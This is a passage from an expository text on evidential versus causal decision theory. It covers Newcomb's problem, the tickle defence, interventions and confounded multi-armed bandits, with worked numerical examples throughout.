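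The defence depends on the agent knowing her own urges accurately. Suppose half of the 500 people with the urge have a strong one and half a weak one, but none of them can tell which they have. Of those with a strong urge, 60% have the lesion and 90% smoke. Of those with a weak urge, 40% have the lesion and 70% smoke. There are still 400 smokers and 100 abstainers in this group, but now 205 of the smokers (51.25%) and 45 of the abstainers (45%) have the lesion. An agent who knows only that she has an urge would see abstaining as evidence that her cancer risk is 6.25 percentage points lower. That is worth $62,500 to her, more than the $1,000 she gets from smoking, so she would abstain.

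Lewis raised this objection in a passage quoted in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023). He granted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge could not face a Newcomb problem. But he thought that a decision theory should also guide people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are, or whose choices result partly from something other than their beliefs and desires.

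Eells also gave a version of the defence for agents who feel no distinct urge. He assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to an action only by shaping the beliefs and desires that make the action look best to her. If she already knows those beliefs and desires, she learns nothing more about the common cause from making the choice. Eells called such a fact about one's own beliefs and desires a "metatickle".

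The metatickle defence applies to Newcomb's problem as well as to the smoking lesion. The predictor must have based the forecast on something about how the agent makes decisions. If the agent knows her beliefs and desires, and they alone determine her choice, then taking one box is no further evidence that the opaque box is full, so she should take both.

An evidentialist who wants to smoke and take one box has to explain why introspection reveals the lesion's effect on her but not what the predictor found. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that EDT recommends managing the news, but deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, because other decision theories also recommend one-boxing.

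### Ratifiable choices

Jeffrey, who then wanted EDT to recommend two-boxing, added a ratifiability test to his theory in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best to the agent assuming she has decided on it. To apply the test, she has to distinguish deciding from acting. For example, she might decide to take one box but end up taking both.

Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate about decisions and knows nothing about slips of the hand. If the agent assumes she has decided on one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.9, whichever option she then takes. Taking both would be worth $1,000 more, so the decision to take one box is not ratifiable. If she assumes she has decided on both, the probability is 0.1 and taking both is still worth $1,000 more, so two-boxing is ratifiable. An agent who conditions on her decision therefore compares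 the options as a causal agent does.

The result changes if the predictor can foresee the slips too. Suppose the forecast is 90% accurate about what the agent finally takes, whatever she decided. Given that she decided on one box but took both, the opaque box is full with probability 0.1. Taking both is then worth $101,000, while taking one box as decided is worth $900,000, so one-boxing is ratifiable and, by the same calculation, two-boxing is not. Ratifiability therefore gives the causal answer only if the decision screens off the action from the prediction.

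Writing about the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners separately choose whether to inform on each other, Jeffrey said that by knowing his own decision he would know "nearly as much" about the other's choice as he would after acting, so acting would add little evidence. In Newcomb's problem, though, even a very weak remaining correlation between the act and the prediction favours one-boxing, so knowing the decision may not be enough to give the causal answer, which is to take both boxes.

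### Can deliberation remove the correlation?

One-boxing may be strong evidence of a full box when the agent starts deliberating, but on Jeffrey's and Eells's account it is no evidence by the time she finishes. Huttegger objects that they did not explain how the agent gets from the first state to the second. Skyrms had tried to model this process in 1982 and concluded that the agent might never reach the second state.

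In Skyrms's model, the agent has some probability x of taking both boxes. She raises x whenever taking both has the higher evidential value and lowers it whenever taking one does. Taking one has the higher value whenever the gap, defined as the probability of a full box given one-boxing minus its probability given two-boxing, is more than 0.001. If the gap never changes, an agent who starts with a large gap will end up taking one box. Skyrms represented Eells's idea that self-knowledge removes the correlation by assuming that the gap shrinks continuously to zero as the agent becomes certain of either option.

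For example, let the gap be 3.2 × x × (1 − x), which is 0.8 when the agent is evenly undecided. The gap equals 0.001 when x is about 0.0003 or 0.9997. An agent who starts between these values moves toward one-boxing until x falls to 0.0003. There the two options tie and she stops, almost sure that she will take one box. If she became any surer, two-boxing would look better and she would move back. She becomes certain of two-boxing only if she starts with x above 0.9997.

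Eells responded by adding the agent's urgency to decide, which would push her out of such indecision. Huttegger thinks this creates a new decision theory rather than defending the evidential one, because the urgency is not among the preferences that EDT uses. He also doubts that urgency alone would lead her to take two boxes rather than one.

His own answer is that the agent has no good reason to stop thinking when the options tie. The two conditional probabilities still differ by 0.001 at that point, so her choice carries information about the box that she has not taken into account. In Huttegger's model, they keep moving toward each other whichever option she currently favours, and stay equal once they meet.

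Suppose she begins with a 0.9 probability of a full box given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, so she leans toward one-boxing. As she thinks about her own attitudes, the probabilities move to 0.7 and 0.3. One-boxing still has the higher expected payoff, $700,000 to $301,000. Eventually the probabilities reach 0.5004 and 0.4996, and two-boxing has the higher expected payoff, $500,600 to $500,400. She then starts leaning toward two-boxing and eventually becomes certain that she will take both boxes.

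The final probability of 0.5 comes from the simplifying assumption that the two conditional probabilities always add up to 1. Huttegger also gives a version without it. With some further stipulations, the agent in that version becomes certain that she will take both boxes and that the opaque one is empty.

In the model, two-boxing follows from the assumption that deliberation removes the correlation. Huttegger expects deliberation to remove the correlation when the agent acts with what he calls integrity, meaning that her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she accepts as correct. She must also be able to learn all the relevant facts about these by reflection. If she thinks the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can find out herself, some of the gap may remain. She could still take both boxes, but in the example only if the gap fell from 0.8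 to below 0.001.

Huttegger replies to Lewis that we should compare the best version of each decision theory, applied by agents who can follow it. He adds that an agent without integrity is in an uncomfortable position under CDT too, because although she will take both boxes, she has to accept that something other than her reasons may be determining what she does. His reply is fair as a comparison of ideal agents, but Newcomb's story is naturally filled in with a predictor who understands the agent better than she understands herself, and then conditioning on her beliefs and desires may still leave her taking one box.

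### Causes as patterns of independence

In *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, the researcher Paul Christiano lets evidentialists use causal diagrams but interprets them statistically. A causal diagram implies that some variables are independent of others once certain facts are known. He argues that these independence relationships are all that matters about causation when an evidentialist makes a decision.

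In the barometer example from the first section, we can add a variable for the householder's decision to push the needle, with an arrow from the decision to the reading. If she believes her decision is independent of the air pressure and the storm, her P(storm | I push the needle to "low") is 0.31. Her P(storm | the reading is low) can still be 0.8 when nobody has touched the needle. She gets the causal answer by conditioning on how the reading came to be low, as well as on the reading itself.

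The general argument uses the earlier formulas for P(o | a) and P(o | do(a)), which differ only in how they weight the possible values of z, the direct causes of the action. If the agent already knows z, both formulas put all the weight on its actual value and reduce to P(o | a, z). Christiano therefore gives two conditions under which EDT and CDT agree. The agent's beliefs must satisfy the independences that the causal diagram implies, and she must condition on making her decision after receiving the particular inputs that led to it, not just on the action.

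Some commenters on the post thought that this assumed causation without saying so. One pointed out that a diagram in which A influences B and B influences C implies the same independences as a diagram with both arrows reversed, so the independences alone can't distinguish the two. The reply was that adding the agent's decision, with an arrow into A, makes the two diagrams different. If A influences B and B influences C, the decision is evidence about C. With those two arrows reversed, A is a collider and the decision is independent of C. This helps with the effects of the agent's own action, but the agent still needs a reason to believe one set of independences rather than the other.

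Another commenter objected that knowing which facts are inputs to the decision is already causal knowledge. Defenders of the post answered that every agent has to know its own inputs to decide at all. That is plausible for a simple program that receives a list of numbers, but less so for a person, whose mood may affect a choice without her noticing. One comment observed that an agent can't condition on the value of an input she has no access to, which repeats Lewis's objection to the tickle defence.

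The usual formula for P(o | a) also fails for actions that the agent is certain not to take, because it divides by P(a), which is then zero. Yet the agent may need to know P(o | a) to reject the action. One suggested repair is to give every action a tiny chance of happening at random and then let that chance shrink to zero. If an action happened only through this noise, its conditional and causal probabilities would be equal, because the noise would act as a small randomised trial of the agent's own behaviour.

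The comments also discuss prediction markets. In some of these, people bet on what will happen if politicians adopt a policy, and voters may use the prices to decide whether to support it. But politicians might adopt a stimulus policy mainly when they expect a recession. Bettors would then be right to predict low growth given the policy, even if the policy raised growth. To know whether her support would do any good, a voter would need a different conditional probability from the one in the market.

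Christiano expects EDT and CDT to disagree in some cases. If two agents are identical, or if someone can predict an agent's decision by reasoning accurately about it, he expects an EDT agent to treat the resulting correlation much like a causal connection and a CDT agent to ignore it.

### When the best act is to do nothing

All these defences try to remove a misleading correlation between the action and the outcome. Vassend offers a case with no such correlation. In it, your computer usually works but sometimes freezes, there is no repair shop nearby, and you know nothing about computers. You should leave it alone, because doing so won't change how it works and trying to fix it will probably make it worse.

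His formal version has the same structure as a heater with a thermostat. Suppose that half of all days are cold and half are warm, and that the house is comfortable when the heater is on during a cold day or off during a warm one. The thermostat puts the heater in the right state on 90% of each kind of day. The owner can't tell whether a day is cold or warm. If she forces the heater on, the house will be comfortable only on cold days, and if she forces it off, only on warm days, so the probability of comfort is 0.5 either way. She should leave the thermostat in control, which keeps the house comfortable on 90% of days.

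Vassend thinks two beliefs justify this choice. The first is that leaving the heater alone does not change the probability of comfort, and the second is that forcing it on or off lowers that probability. In terms of conditional probability, P(comfort | leave alone) equals P(comfort), while P(comfort | force on) and P(comfort | force off) are both less than P(comfort).

He argues that these statements contradict each other. The unconditional probability of comfort must be an average of the conditional probabilities for the three acts. If two of them are below the average, the third has to be above it. Suppose the owner thinks there is an 80% chance that she will leave the heater alone and a 10% chance of each kind of interference:

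P(comfort) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.82

It now seems that leaving the heater alone raises the chance of comfort from 0.82 to 0.9, even though this doesn't affect the heater. CDT avoids this result by starting from the undisturbed system's probabilities, which change if the heater is forced on or off and stay the same if it is left alone.

According to Vassend, conditioning on confounders can't help because the example has no plausible ones. Even if we could hold a background variable fixed, the probability of comfort given its value would still be an average over the three acts, so the same problem would remain.

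The proof has a gap, however. Vassend requires only that some assignment of probabilities to the acts produces the right average, and one such assignment gives "leave alone" a probability of 1. The average is then 0.9, and both beliefs are true. A contradiction arises only if the agent gives interfering a positive probability. An agent who is still deliberating might well do so, but Vassend's argument was not supposed to depend on this.

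More importantly, EDT still recommends the right act. The owner compares 0.9 with 0.5 and 0.5, and doesn't use the unconditional 0.82. Vassend accepts that an evidentialist can reject the first belief and still get this ranking, but he considers it a drawback that she can no longer set her unconditional probability of comfort equal to the 90% she has observed.

It is not clear that she should want to. The house was comfortable on 90% of days when nobody interfered with the heater. If she might interfere today, 90% is her probability of comfort given that she leaves the heater alone, and her overall probability should be lower. She can reason without exact numbers that the house will be comfortable about as often as before if she does nothing, and less often if she interferes.

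An evidentialist can also reply that EDT is a rule for choosing between actions once the agent has her probabilities, and need not explain how she arrived at them. Vassend answers that without some restriction on how she forms them, the dispute disappears, because she could set her P(cancer | smoking) equal to P(cancer | do(smoking)) and get the causal answer every time. He also thinks that a complete theory of rational action should capture the reasons an act is best, and that in his example those reasons are causal.

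The first of these answers overstates how freely an agent using EDT can set her conditional probabilities, because they must still match her beliefs. If she thinks that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right about people like her, and that nothing she knows about herself screens off her choice from the forecast, she can't honestly give a full box the same probability under both options. The two criteria still disagree in that case, however she came by her probabilities.

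His demand for reasons is harder to meet. Of the past days when the heater was on, 90% were comfortable, because the thermostat usually turned it on when it was cold. The evidential owner must not use that 90% as her probability of comfort if she forces the heater on. She needs the 0.5, which is not in the records if nobody has ever forced the heater on. She can work it out only if she believes that, unlike the thermostat, she will not be responding to the weather when she turns the heater on.

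## Is making a decision an intervention?

The heater's owner can write her belief that she is not responding to the weather into her joint distribution by adding a variable, I, for what she does to the heater. I is "idle" when she leaves the thermostat in control, and "set on" or "set off" when she forces the heater into that state. Suppose that over 1,000 days she left the heater alone on 800, forced it on for 100 and forced it off for 100, each time without knowing how cold it was. For the days when the heater was on, she would expect these counts:

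| | Days | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat turned it on | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| Owner forced it on | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Total | 500 | 410 (82%) |

P(comfort | on) is now 0.82, an average over both kinds of day. P(comfort | I = set on) is 0.5, the same as P(comfort | do(on)). Once the distribution includes I, the interventional probability is an ordinary conditional probability, so an agent can use it within EDT.

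Pearl already used variables of this kind, and *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) defined them. An atomic intervention on a variable has one value for doing nothing and one "set" value for each value the variable can take, and it may affect other things only through that variable. For example, suppose someone gives a man a large sum of money and tells him that it is stolen. The gift is an atomic intervention on his wealth if he doesn't care where his money comes from, but not if he does, because it then also affects his happiness directly. An agent therefore still needs causal knowledge to decide which actions count as values of I.

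Heckerman and Shachter call a variable unresponsive to a decision if, in every possible state of the world, it would have the same value whichever option the person took. Assuming that a choice carries no information about the state of the world, they prove that an unresponsive variable is also probabilistically independent of the decision. One-boxers deny that assumption, so the theorem does not settle Newcomb's problem in favour of two-boxing, even though the contents of the opaque box are unresponsive to the player's choice.

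Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, reaches a similar conclusion without an extra variable. Someone who learns that X was set to x learns more than that X equals x, and Huber thinks she should condition on all of it. For an intervention, this means conditioning on X = x together with each possible set of background conditions, then averaging the results, weighted by the prior probabilities of those conditions. He concludes that at least one version of CDT is a kind of EDT. But his average works like the earlier formula for P(o | do(a)). To use it, an agent has to know which variables are background conditions and accept that her action is no evidence about them.

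### One rule for both camps

Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of the debate between the two camps is misplaced. Both can accept Jeffrey's rule of maximising conditional expected utility. They differ over whether to condition on the event of taking one box or on an intervention that brings it about.

In the graph for Newcomb's problem, the player's brain state influences both her choice and the forecast. An intervention adds a new variable that influences the choice and that nothing else in the graph influences. A standard assumption about causal graphs, the causal Markov condition, implies that two variables are independent unless one influences the other, they share a cause, or the agent has conditioned on something that both influence. The intervention is therefore independent of the forecast. Under Jeffrey's rule, the player should then take both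 boxes if she is intervening and one box if she isn't.

Players have little reason to think that they are intervening. As Reuben Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices*, a player who thinks so must also think that the predictor can't foresee her choice, although it has foreseen the choices of people like her. Stern notes that two-boxers could reply that perhaps the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, and a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention. The player should then ignore the possibility that she isn't intervening, however likely it is.

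This is hard to accept as practical advice. A player who is 99% sure that she is not intervening would take both boxes because of the 1% chance that she is, even though she expects the opaque box to be empty.

### An agent who is not sure

Suppose instead that she takes both possibilities seriously. Let q be her credence that her choice is an intervention. If it is, the opaque box is full with probability p whatever she does. If it isn't, the predictor is 90% accurate. The expected payoffs are:

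One box: q × p × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $900,000

Both boxes: q × (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000) + (1 − q) × $101,000

The terms with p cancel, leaving one-boxing ahead by $799,000 − q × $800,000. One-boxing is therefore better unless q exceeds 0.99875, so she should take both boxes only if she believes the chance that she isn't intervening is less than 1 in 800. Even if the predictor is only 60% accurate, the threshold for q is 0.995.

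The calculation assumes that utility is proportional to dollars and that, when people don't intervene, the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. It also assumes that the player's choice is no evidence of whether she is intervening, which could easily be false. Imagine 100,000 players, of whom 1,000 intervene and split evenly between the options. Of the other 99,000, 99 take both boxes and the rest take one. Then 500 of the 599 two-boxers intervened, compared with 500 of the 99,401 one-boxers. Suppose the predictor expected most people to take one box and filled the box for 90% of those who intervened. The chance of a full box is then 0.9 for one-boxers and about 0.77 for two-boxers. The gap has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.13, but a gap of only 0.001 is enough to favor one-boxing.

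Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, objects that Meek and Glymour's advice leaves out agents who are reasonably unsure whether they are intervening and ignores the different ways an agent can fail to intervene. For example, the brain state that the predictor scanned might completely determine a player's choice, or it might only influence the choice, along with a passing mood. If the predictor is 90% accurate in the first case and 60% accurate in the second, and the two cases are equally likely, the threshold for q falls to 0.998.

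Stern argues that the most natural extension of Meek and Glymour's framework to unsure agents fails. He had already raised a related difficulty about agents who are unsure of the causal facts, and Wolfgang Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* gives a numerical example of it. Suppose that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and that an agent can intervene to smoke or to abstain. She gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On the first, her chance of intervening to smoke and her chance of escaping cancer are both 0.9. On the second, both are 0.1. Under each hypothesis, the intervention is independent of cancer. But intervening to smoke is evidence for the first hypothesis, which made that intervention more likely, and raises her credence in it from 0.5 to 0.9. Her probability of escaping cancer is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she intervenes to abstain, it is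 0.18. Jeffrey's rule could therefore lead someone who dislikes smoking to smoke for her health, although she is certain that smoking has no effect on it.

The rule in Stern's earlier paper, *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), avoids this result. It is a variant of Lewis's theory in which the hypotheses, written K, are causal graphs with their probabilities:

Value of a = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(o | do(a), K) × U(a, o)]

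The inner sum runs over outcomes and the outer sum over hypotheses. The weights are the agent's credences before acting. In the smoking example, her probability of escaping cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for both actions, so she chooses not to smoke because she dislikes it.

Stern's 2019 replacement for Meek and Glymour's framework generalises this rule. If the hypotheses also specify whether the agent is intervening, and she conditions on the ordinary act under the hypotheses where she isn't, the weights are q and 1 − q whichever option she considers. The threshold of 0.99875 therefore applies even in the group of 100,000 players, where taking both boxes is a sign that the player intervened.

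### Crystal balls and time travel

If an agent already knows one of an intervention's effects, the intervention can also be evidence about something it doesn't cause. Stern imagines a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be born underweight. A mother's smoking can make a baby underweight, and so can a more dangerous genetic condition. The woman would find smoking slightly unpleasant and has to decide whether to start.

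Suppose one baby in ten has the condition and is certain to be underweight. Of the other babies, half are underweight if the mother smokes and a tenth if she doesn't. Given the oracle's news that the baby will be underweight, the chance that it has the condition is 0.10 / 0.55, or 18%, if she smokes, and 0.10 / 0.19, or 53%, if she doesn't. These figures hold even if her choice is an intervention, because birth weight is a collider and she has conditioned on it. Jeffrey's rule can therefore recommend smoking, although smoking does nothing to prevent a genetic condition.

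*Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock, 2015) extends Meek and Glymour's analysis to situations such as those involving crystal balls or time travellers. A crystal ball shows an agent the result of her choice before she makes it. A time traveller who hopes to save the library of Alexandria already knows that the books were lost. Causal graphs can represent both situations because an arrow can run from a later event to an earlier one.

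Hitchcock calls his position "causal decision metatheory". Stern explains in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* that, on this view, an agent should use a causal model to make clear what she assumes about the causes and what question she is asking. The question matters in Stern's example, where smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs and an oracle tells a woman that her lungs will blacken. If she asks what her risk of cancer is given black lungs, smoking makes no difference, so she may as well enjoy it. If she asks how her risk would differ between smoking and abstaining, smoking looks dangerous. Standard versions of CDT disagree about what she should do.

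Stern considers a stricter idea of choice that would solve the problems that the uncertain hypotheses and the oracle raise for Meek and Glymour's proposal. On this idea, a choice is genuine only if the chances just beforehand don't favour any option. The two hypotheses about smoking then couldn't differ in how likely she was to intervene to smoke, so intervening wouldn't be evidence for either. Stern finds the view attractive because it solves both problems, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is true.

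The view fits badly with Newcomb's problem. Suppose that, whatever the forecast was, the chance that a player takes one box is still one half just before she chooses. Then a predictor who works from past facts can beat a coin toss only by luck, and a player who trusts the predictor's record would have to conclude that she has no genuine choice.

### Doing without interventions

Schwarz doubts that decision theory needs interventions. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the player's brain state completely determines her choice, and the predictor makes mistakes only because its scan of her brain is imperfect. Nothing else can set the choice, so there is no intervention to condition on. Yet she still has to decide, as does a robot whose program determines what it will do.

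In another version, random electrical fluctuations in a player's muscles sometimes make her take one box or two. These are interventions in the technical sense because they have nothing to do with her brain state. But she doesn't control them, and how well people do when their muscles twitch doesn't tell her what she should choose.

Schwarz proposes to keep Stern's 2017 rule but replace do(a) with plain a. In Newcomb's problem, he uses one hypothesis on which the opaque box is certainly full and another on which it is certainly empty. Under either hypothesis, taking one box gives no further evidence about what is inside, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Schwarz acknowledges that this is basically the theory of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal models as the hypotheses.

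The result depends on how finely the agent divides the hypotheses. If she uses a single hypothesis that includes the predictor's 90% accuracy and leaves the contents of the box open, conditioning on one-boxing gives a 0.9 chance of a full box, so she should take one box. Schwarz finds the finer division natural because the contents are no longer a matter of chance when she decides. But an evidentialist can reply that she still doesn't know the contents, and that her choice is evidence about them. In a follow-up post, *IDT again*, Schwarz reports that Stern convinced him in conversation that "things are not so easy".

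### Choices that the past determines

A choice can fail to be an intervention without being inevitable. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Boris Kment argues that which decision theory an agent should use depends on whether her choice is inevitable. He thinks she should hold fixed the facts that her decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws of nature. In his view, she should use CDT if she is sure that these facts leave all her options open, and EDT if she is sure that they determine what she will do.

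Suppose the past and the laws of nature guarantee that the predictor is right. Those facts then rule out taking both boxes and finding the million, and Kment regards imagining that outcome as wishful thinking. His view also avoids what he considers CDT's mistakes about bets on the past and the laws.

An agent who isn't sure whether these facts determine her action should take a weighted average:

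Value of a = w × (evidential value if they determine it) + (1 − w) × (causal value if they don't)

The weight w is her credence that the unaffected facts determine whether she does a, given that they are compatible with her doing it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that they determine her choice, and that if they do, one-boxing and two-boxing are equally likely. One-boxing is then compatible with the facts in the 50% of cases where nothing determines her choice and in the 25% where they determine that she one-boxes. So w is 0.25 / 0.75, or one third, for one-boxing, and the same for two-boxing. If the predictor is 90% accurate when her choice is determined, and the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty when it isn't, one-boxing is worth about $633,000 and two-boxing about $368,000. If she changes only her 50% credence that her choice is determined, one-boxing remains better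 until she is about 99.75% sure that nothing determines it.

Kment also discusses an objection about choices that the past makes almost certain. Suppose a player is certain that the past made one of her options 99.99% likely but didn't guarantee it. If she thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she then becomes certain that the past does guarantee her choice, and the predictor is 99% accurate, the value of one-boxing changes sharply to $990,000 and that of two-boxing to $11,000.

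He replies that she should assess each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it. If those facts leave both options open, she learns nothing about the box from this assumption. If they determine her choice, an option is possible only if she is going to take it, so the assumption is strong evidence about the forecast. This explains where the jump comes from, but doesn't make it much easier to accept. Her choice can be almost as closely tied to the forecast when the past makes one option 99.99% likely as when the past guarantees it, yet Kment's theory gives the connection no weight in the first case.

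### What could count as evidence?

An agent's feeling that she is choosing freely is weak evidence that her choice is an intervention. She may have the same feeling even if her brain state determines her choice, and as critics of the tickle defence point out, people don't always know what causes their choices.

A record of forecasts about her own choices would be more useful. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that all of her choices in these games are interventions or that none are. The forecasts would be right half the time in the first case and 90% of the time in the second. Ten correct forecasts in a row would lower q from 0.5 to about 0.003. Seven correct and seven wrong would instead raise it to about 0.9992, enough for her to take both boxes.

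Poor forecasts would not prove that her choices are interventions, since a predictor with a better scanner might predict them well. For the decision about the boxes, though, all that matters is whether her choice is related to this predictor's forecast. A patient deciding whether to take a drug needs to know whether her choice is related to the other causes of her recovery, and she couldn't learn that from a record of forecasts about boxes.

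A record of choices is even less help with Kment's question. Suppose an observer watched 10,000 choices and knew which option the past favoured each time. If the past made each favoured option 99.99% likely, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no exceptions, and that record would look the same as one in which the past had guaranteed every choice.

The player could also toss a coin and do whatever it shows. Like randomisation in a medical trial, this would stop her brain state from influencing her choice. But it would leave the choice between one box and two to chance, and she wanted to know which to choose. If she is willing to overrule the coin, her brain state can influence her choice again, and the predictor may have foreseen that she would overrule it.

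## What if neither observation nor experiment identifies the best action?

Choosing an action at random removes the effect of hidden influences on the choice, but it also discards any information the agent's own inclination carries about them. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a casino with two slot machines that look equally good both in records of gamblers' choices and in a randomised trial. Yet a gambler who takes her own inclination into account can win three times as often as the other customers.

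### The greedy casino

The casino has found that it can predict which machine a gambler will play from whether she is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. Gamblers don't know this about themselves. A sober gambler goes to machine 1 when the lights are off and to machine 2 when they are blinking, and a drunk gambler does the opposite. D is 1 if the gambler is drunk and 0 if she is sober, and B is 1 if the lights are blinking and 0 if they are off. She is inclined to play machine 2 when exactly one of D and B is 1. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and the lights blink half of the time for drunk and sober gamblers alike, so the four combinations are equally common.

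The machines can sense whether a player is drunk, which lets the casino set the probability of a win separately for each combination:

| | Inclined to play | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, lights blinking | Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, lights off | Machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk, lights blinking | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

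In every row, the gambler is drawn to the worse machine. Someone who watches the casino floor will see machine 1 played only in the top and bottom rows and machine 2 only in the middle two:

P(win | machine 1) = (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15

P(win | machine 2) = (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15

The law requires a win rate of at least 30%, so the state sends inspectors. They pay randomly chosen gamblers to play a machine picked by chance, which makes all four rows equally common for each machine:

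P(win | do(machine 1)) = (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30

P(win | do(machine 2)) = (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.30

The casino passes the inspection while paying its ordinary customers half the legal minimum. Neither set of figures gives a gambler a reason to prefer one machine to the other. But if she notices which machine she is about to play and then plays the other, her chances of winning in the four rows are 0.50, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.40, or 0.45 on average.

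She can work this out without seeing the payout table. Of the gamblers whom the inspectors sent to machine 2, half were going to play it anyway, and they won 15% of the time. Let w be the win rate among the other half, who would have played machine 1. Then:

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × w

So w is 0.45. The calculation requires the observational and interventional win rates and the share of gamblers inclined to each machine.

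### Acting against one's inclination

The 0.45 is how often gamblers inclined to play machine 1 would win if they played machine 2 instead. If X is the machine a gambler is inclined to play and Y_a is her result if she plays machine a (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), then E(Y_a | X = x) is the average result of playing a among gamblers inclined to play x. For those inclined to play machine 1, E(Y_1 | X = 1) = 0.15 and E(Y_2 | X = 1) = 0.45.

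The difference between two such averages is the effect of treatment on the treated, which is the effect on people who would choose the treatment themselves. Among gamblers who naturally choose machine 1, playing it rather than machine 2 lowers the win rate by 30 percentage points, but in the whole population it makes no difference. Both figures are correct, but a gambler who knows which group she belongs to should use that group's figure.

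Bareinboim and his co-authors turn this into a rule, the regret decision criterion. An agent with inclination x should choose the action a that maximises E(Y_a | X = x), even if a is not x. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call the same rule the counterfactual decision criterion. They prove that the best policy that considers the inclination never does worse than the best policy that ignores it, because an agent who can consider her inclination can also disregard it.

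The two policies do equally well when the inclination and the outcome have no common cause, and they can also do equally well when there is one. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where doctors give drug A to the oldest fifth of patients, who don't recover on either drug, and drug B to everyone else. If the model's one adjustable number is set to make drug B ten points worse overall, the recovery rates in the records are 0% for A and 37.5% for B, but giving everyone the same drug would cure 40% with A and 30% with B. Half of the patients whom doctors are inclined to give B would recover on A, and the choice makes no difference for the rest. The clinic can therefore give everyone drug A and ignore the doctors' inclinations, although age confounds its records.

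### When the averages disagree

The casino's figures could look like a coincidence, since all the averages tie. Bareinboim and his co-authors therefore give a second pair of machines, with the same gamblers and the same inclinations:

| | Inclined to play | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | Machine 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Sober, lights blinking | Machine 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
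| Drunk, lights off | Machine 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Drunk, lights blinking | Machine 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

On the casino floor, players of machine 1 win 40% of the time and players of machine 2 win only 15%. In a randomised trial, machine 2 does slightly better, winning 37.5% of the time against 35% for machine 1. A gambler who relied on the casino floor records and always played machine 1 would win 35% of the time rather than 40%, because she would also be playing it when she felt drawn to machine 2. If she relied on the trial and always played machine 2, she would win 37.5% of the time.

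Gamblers would win more often by going against their inclination than by relying on either observation or experiment. Those drawn to machine 1 would win 60% of the time on machine 2, and those drawn to machine 2 would win 30% of the time on machine 1, for an average of 45%. The better machine depends on the gambler's inclination, but the trial results don't show this because they average over gamblers with different inclinations.

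The causal criterion can account for this, because the causal value of an action depends on what the agent knows when she chooses. In the same way, the doctor who knew a patient's sex could use the recovery rates for that sex. If a gambler in the original casino knows that she is drawn to machine 1, the causal value of playing machine 2 is P(win | do(machine 2), drawn to machine 1), which is 0.45. She would be wrong to use the average from the inspectors' trial when she knows something relevant that they didn't record.

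An evidential agent can get the same answer from P(win | plays machine 2, drawn to machine 1). She conditions on a fact about herself, as in the tickle defence, but here doing so adds useful information she would otherwise have ignored rather than removing a misleading correlation.

The evidential and causal probabilities are equal only if drunkenness and the lights have no further influence on whether a gambler overrules her inclination. Suppose that in the original casino everyone hears about the trick, but only sober gamblers have the self-control to use it. Then those who switch machines win 50% of the time and those who don't win 20%. For a gambler who knows her inclination but not whether she is drunk, the true chances of winning are 45% if she switches and 15% if she stays. Switching still looks better in the new records, but they overstate how well either policy works.

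### What the simulations compared

In machine learning, a multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options, such as slot machines, whose payout rates the player must discover by playing. In Thompson sampling, a standard method, the program keeps a range of plausible win rates for each machine, draws one value at random from each range and plays the machine with the highest draw. As wins and losses accumulate, the ranges narrow and the program usually settles on the best machine.

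Bareinboim and his co-authors ran three versions on both pairs of machines. The standard version ignored the inclination. Another treated it as a context, keeping separate win rates for each inclination. Their own version, Causal Thompson Sampling, also used the inclination and started with the win rates from the casino floor. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 1,000 plays each. They measured regret, which is how many fewer wins a player gets than someone who always knows the best machine for the current combination of drunkenness and lights.

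| Average regret after 1,000 plays | Greedy casino | Machines whose averages disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores inclination | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Uses inclination as context | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal Thompson Sampling | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The top row roughly matches what the payout tables predict. In the greedy casino, a player who ignores her inclination can expect 300 wins, while the best possible player can expect 450, and more practice won't reduce that difference per play. For the other pair, always playing machine 2 would give an expected regret of 75, and choosing at random would give 87.5. The standard program's regret was 83.56, so it had made little progress in telling the machines apart.

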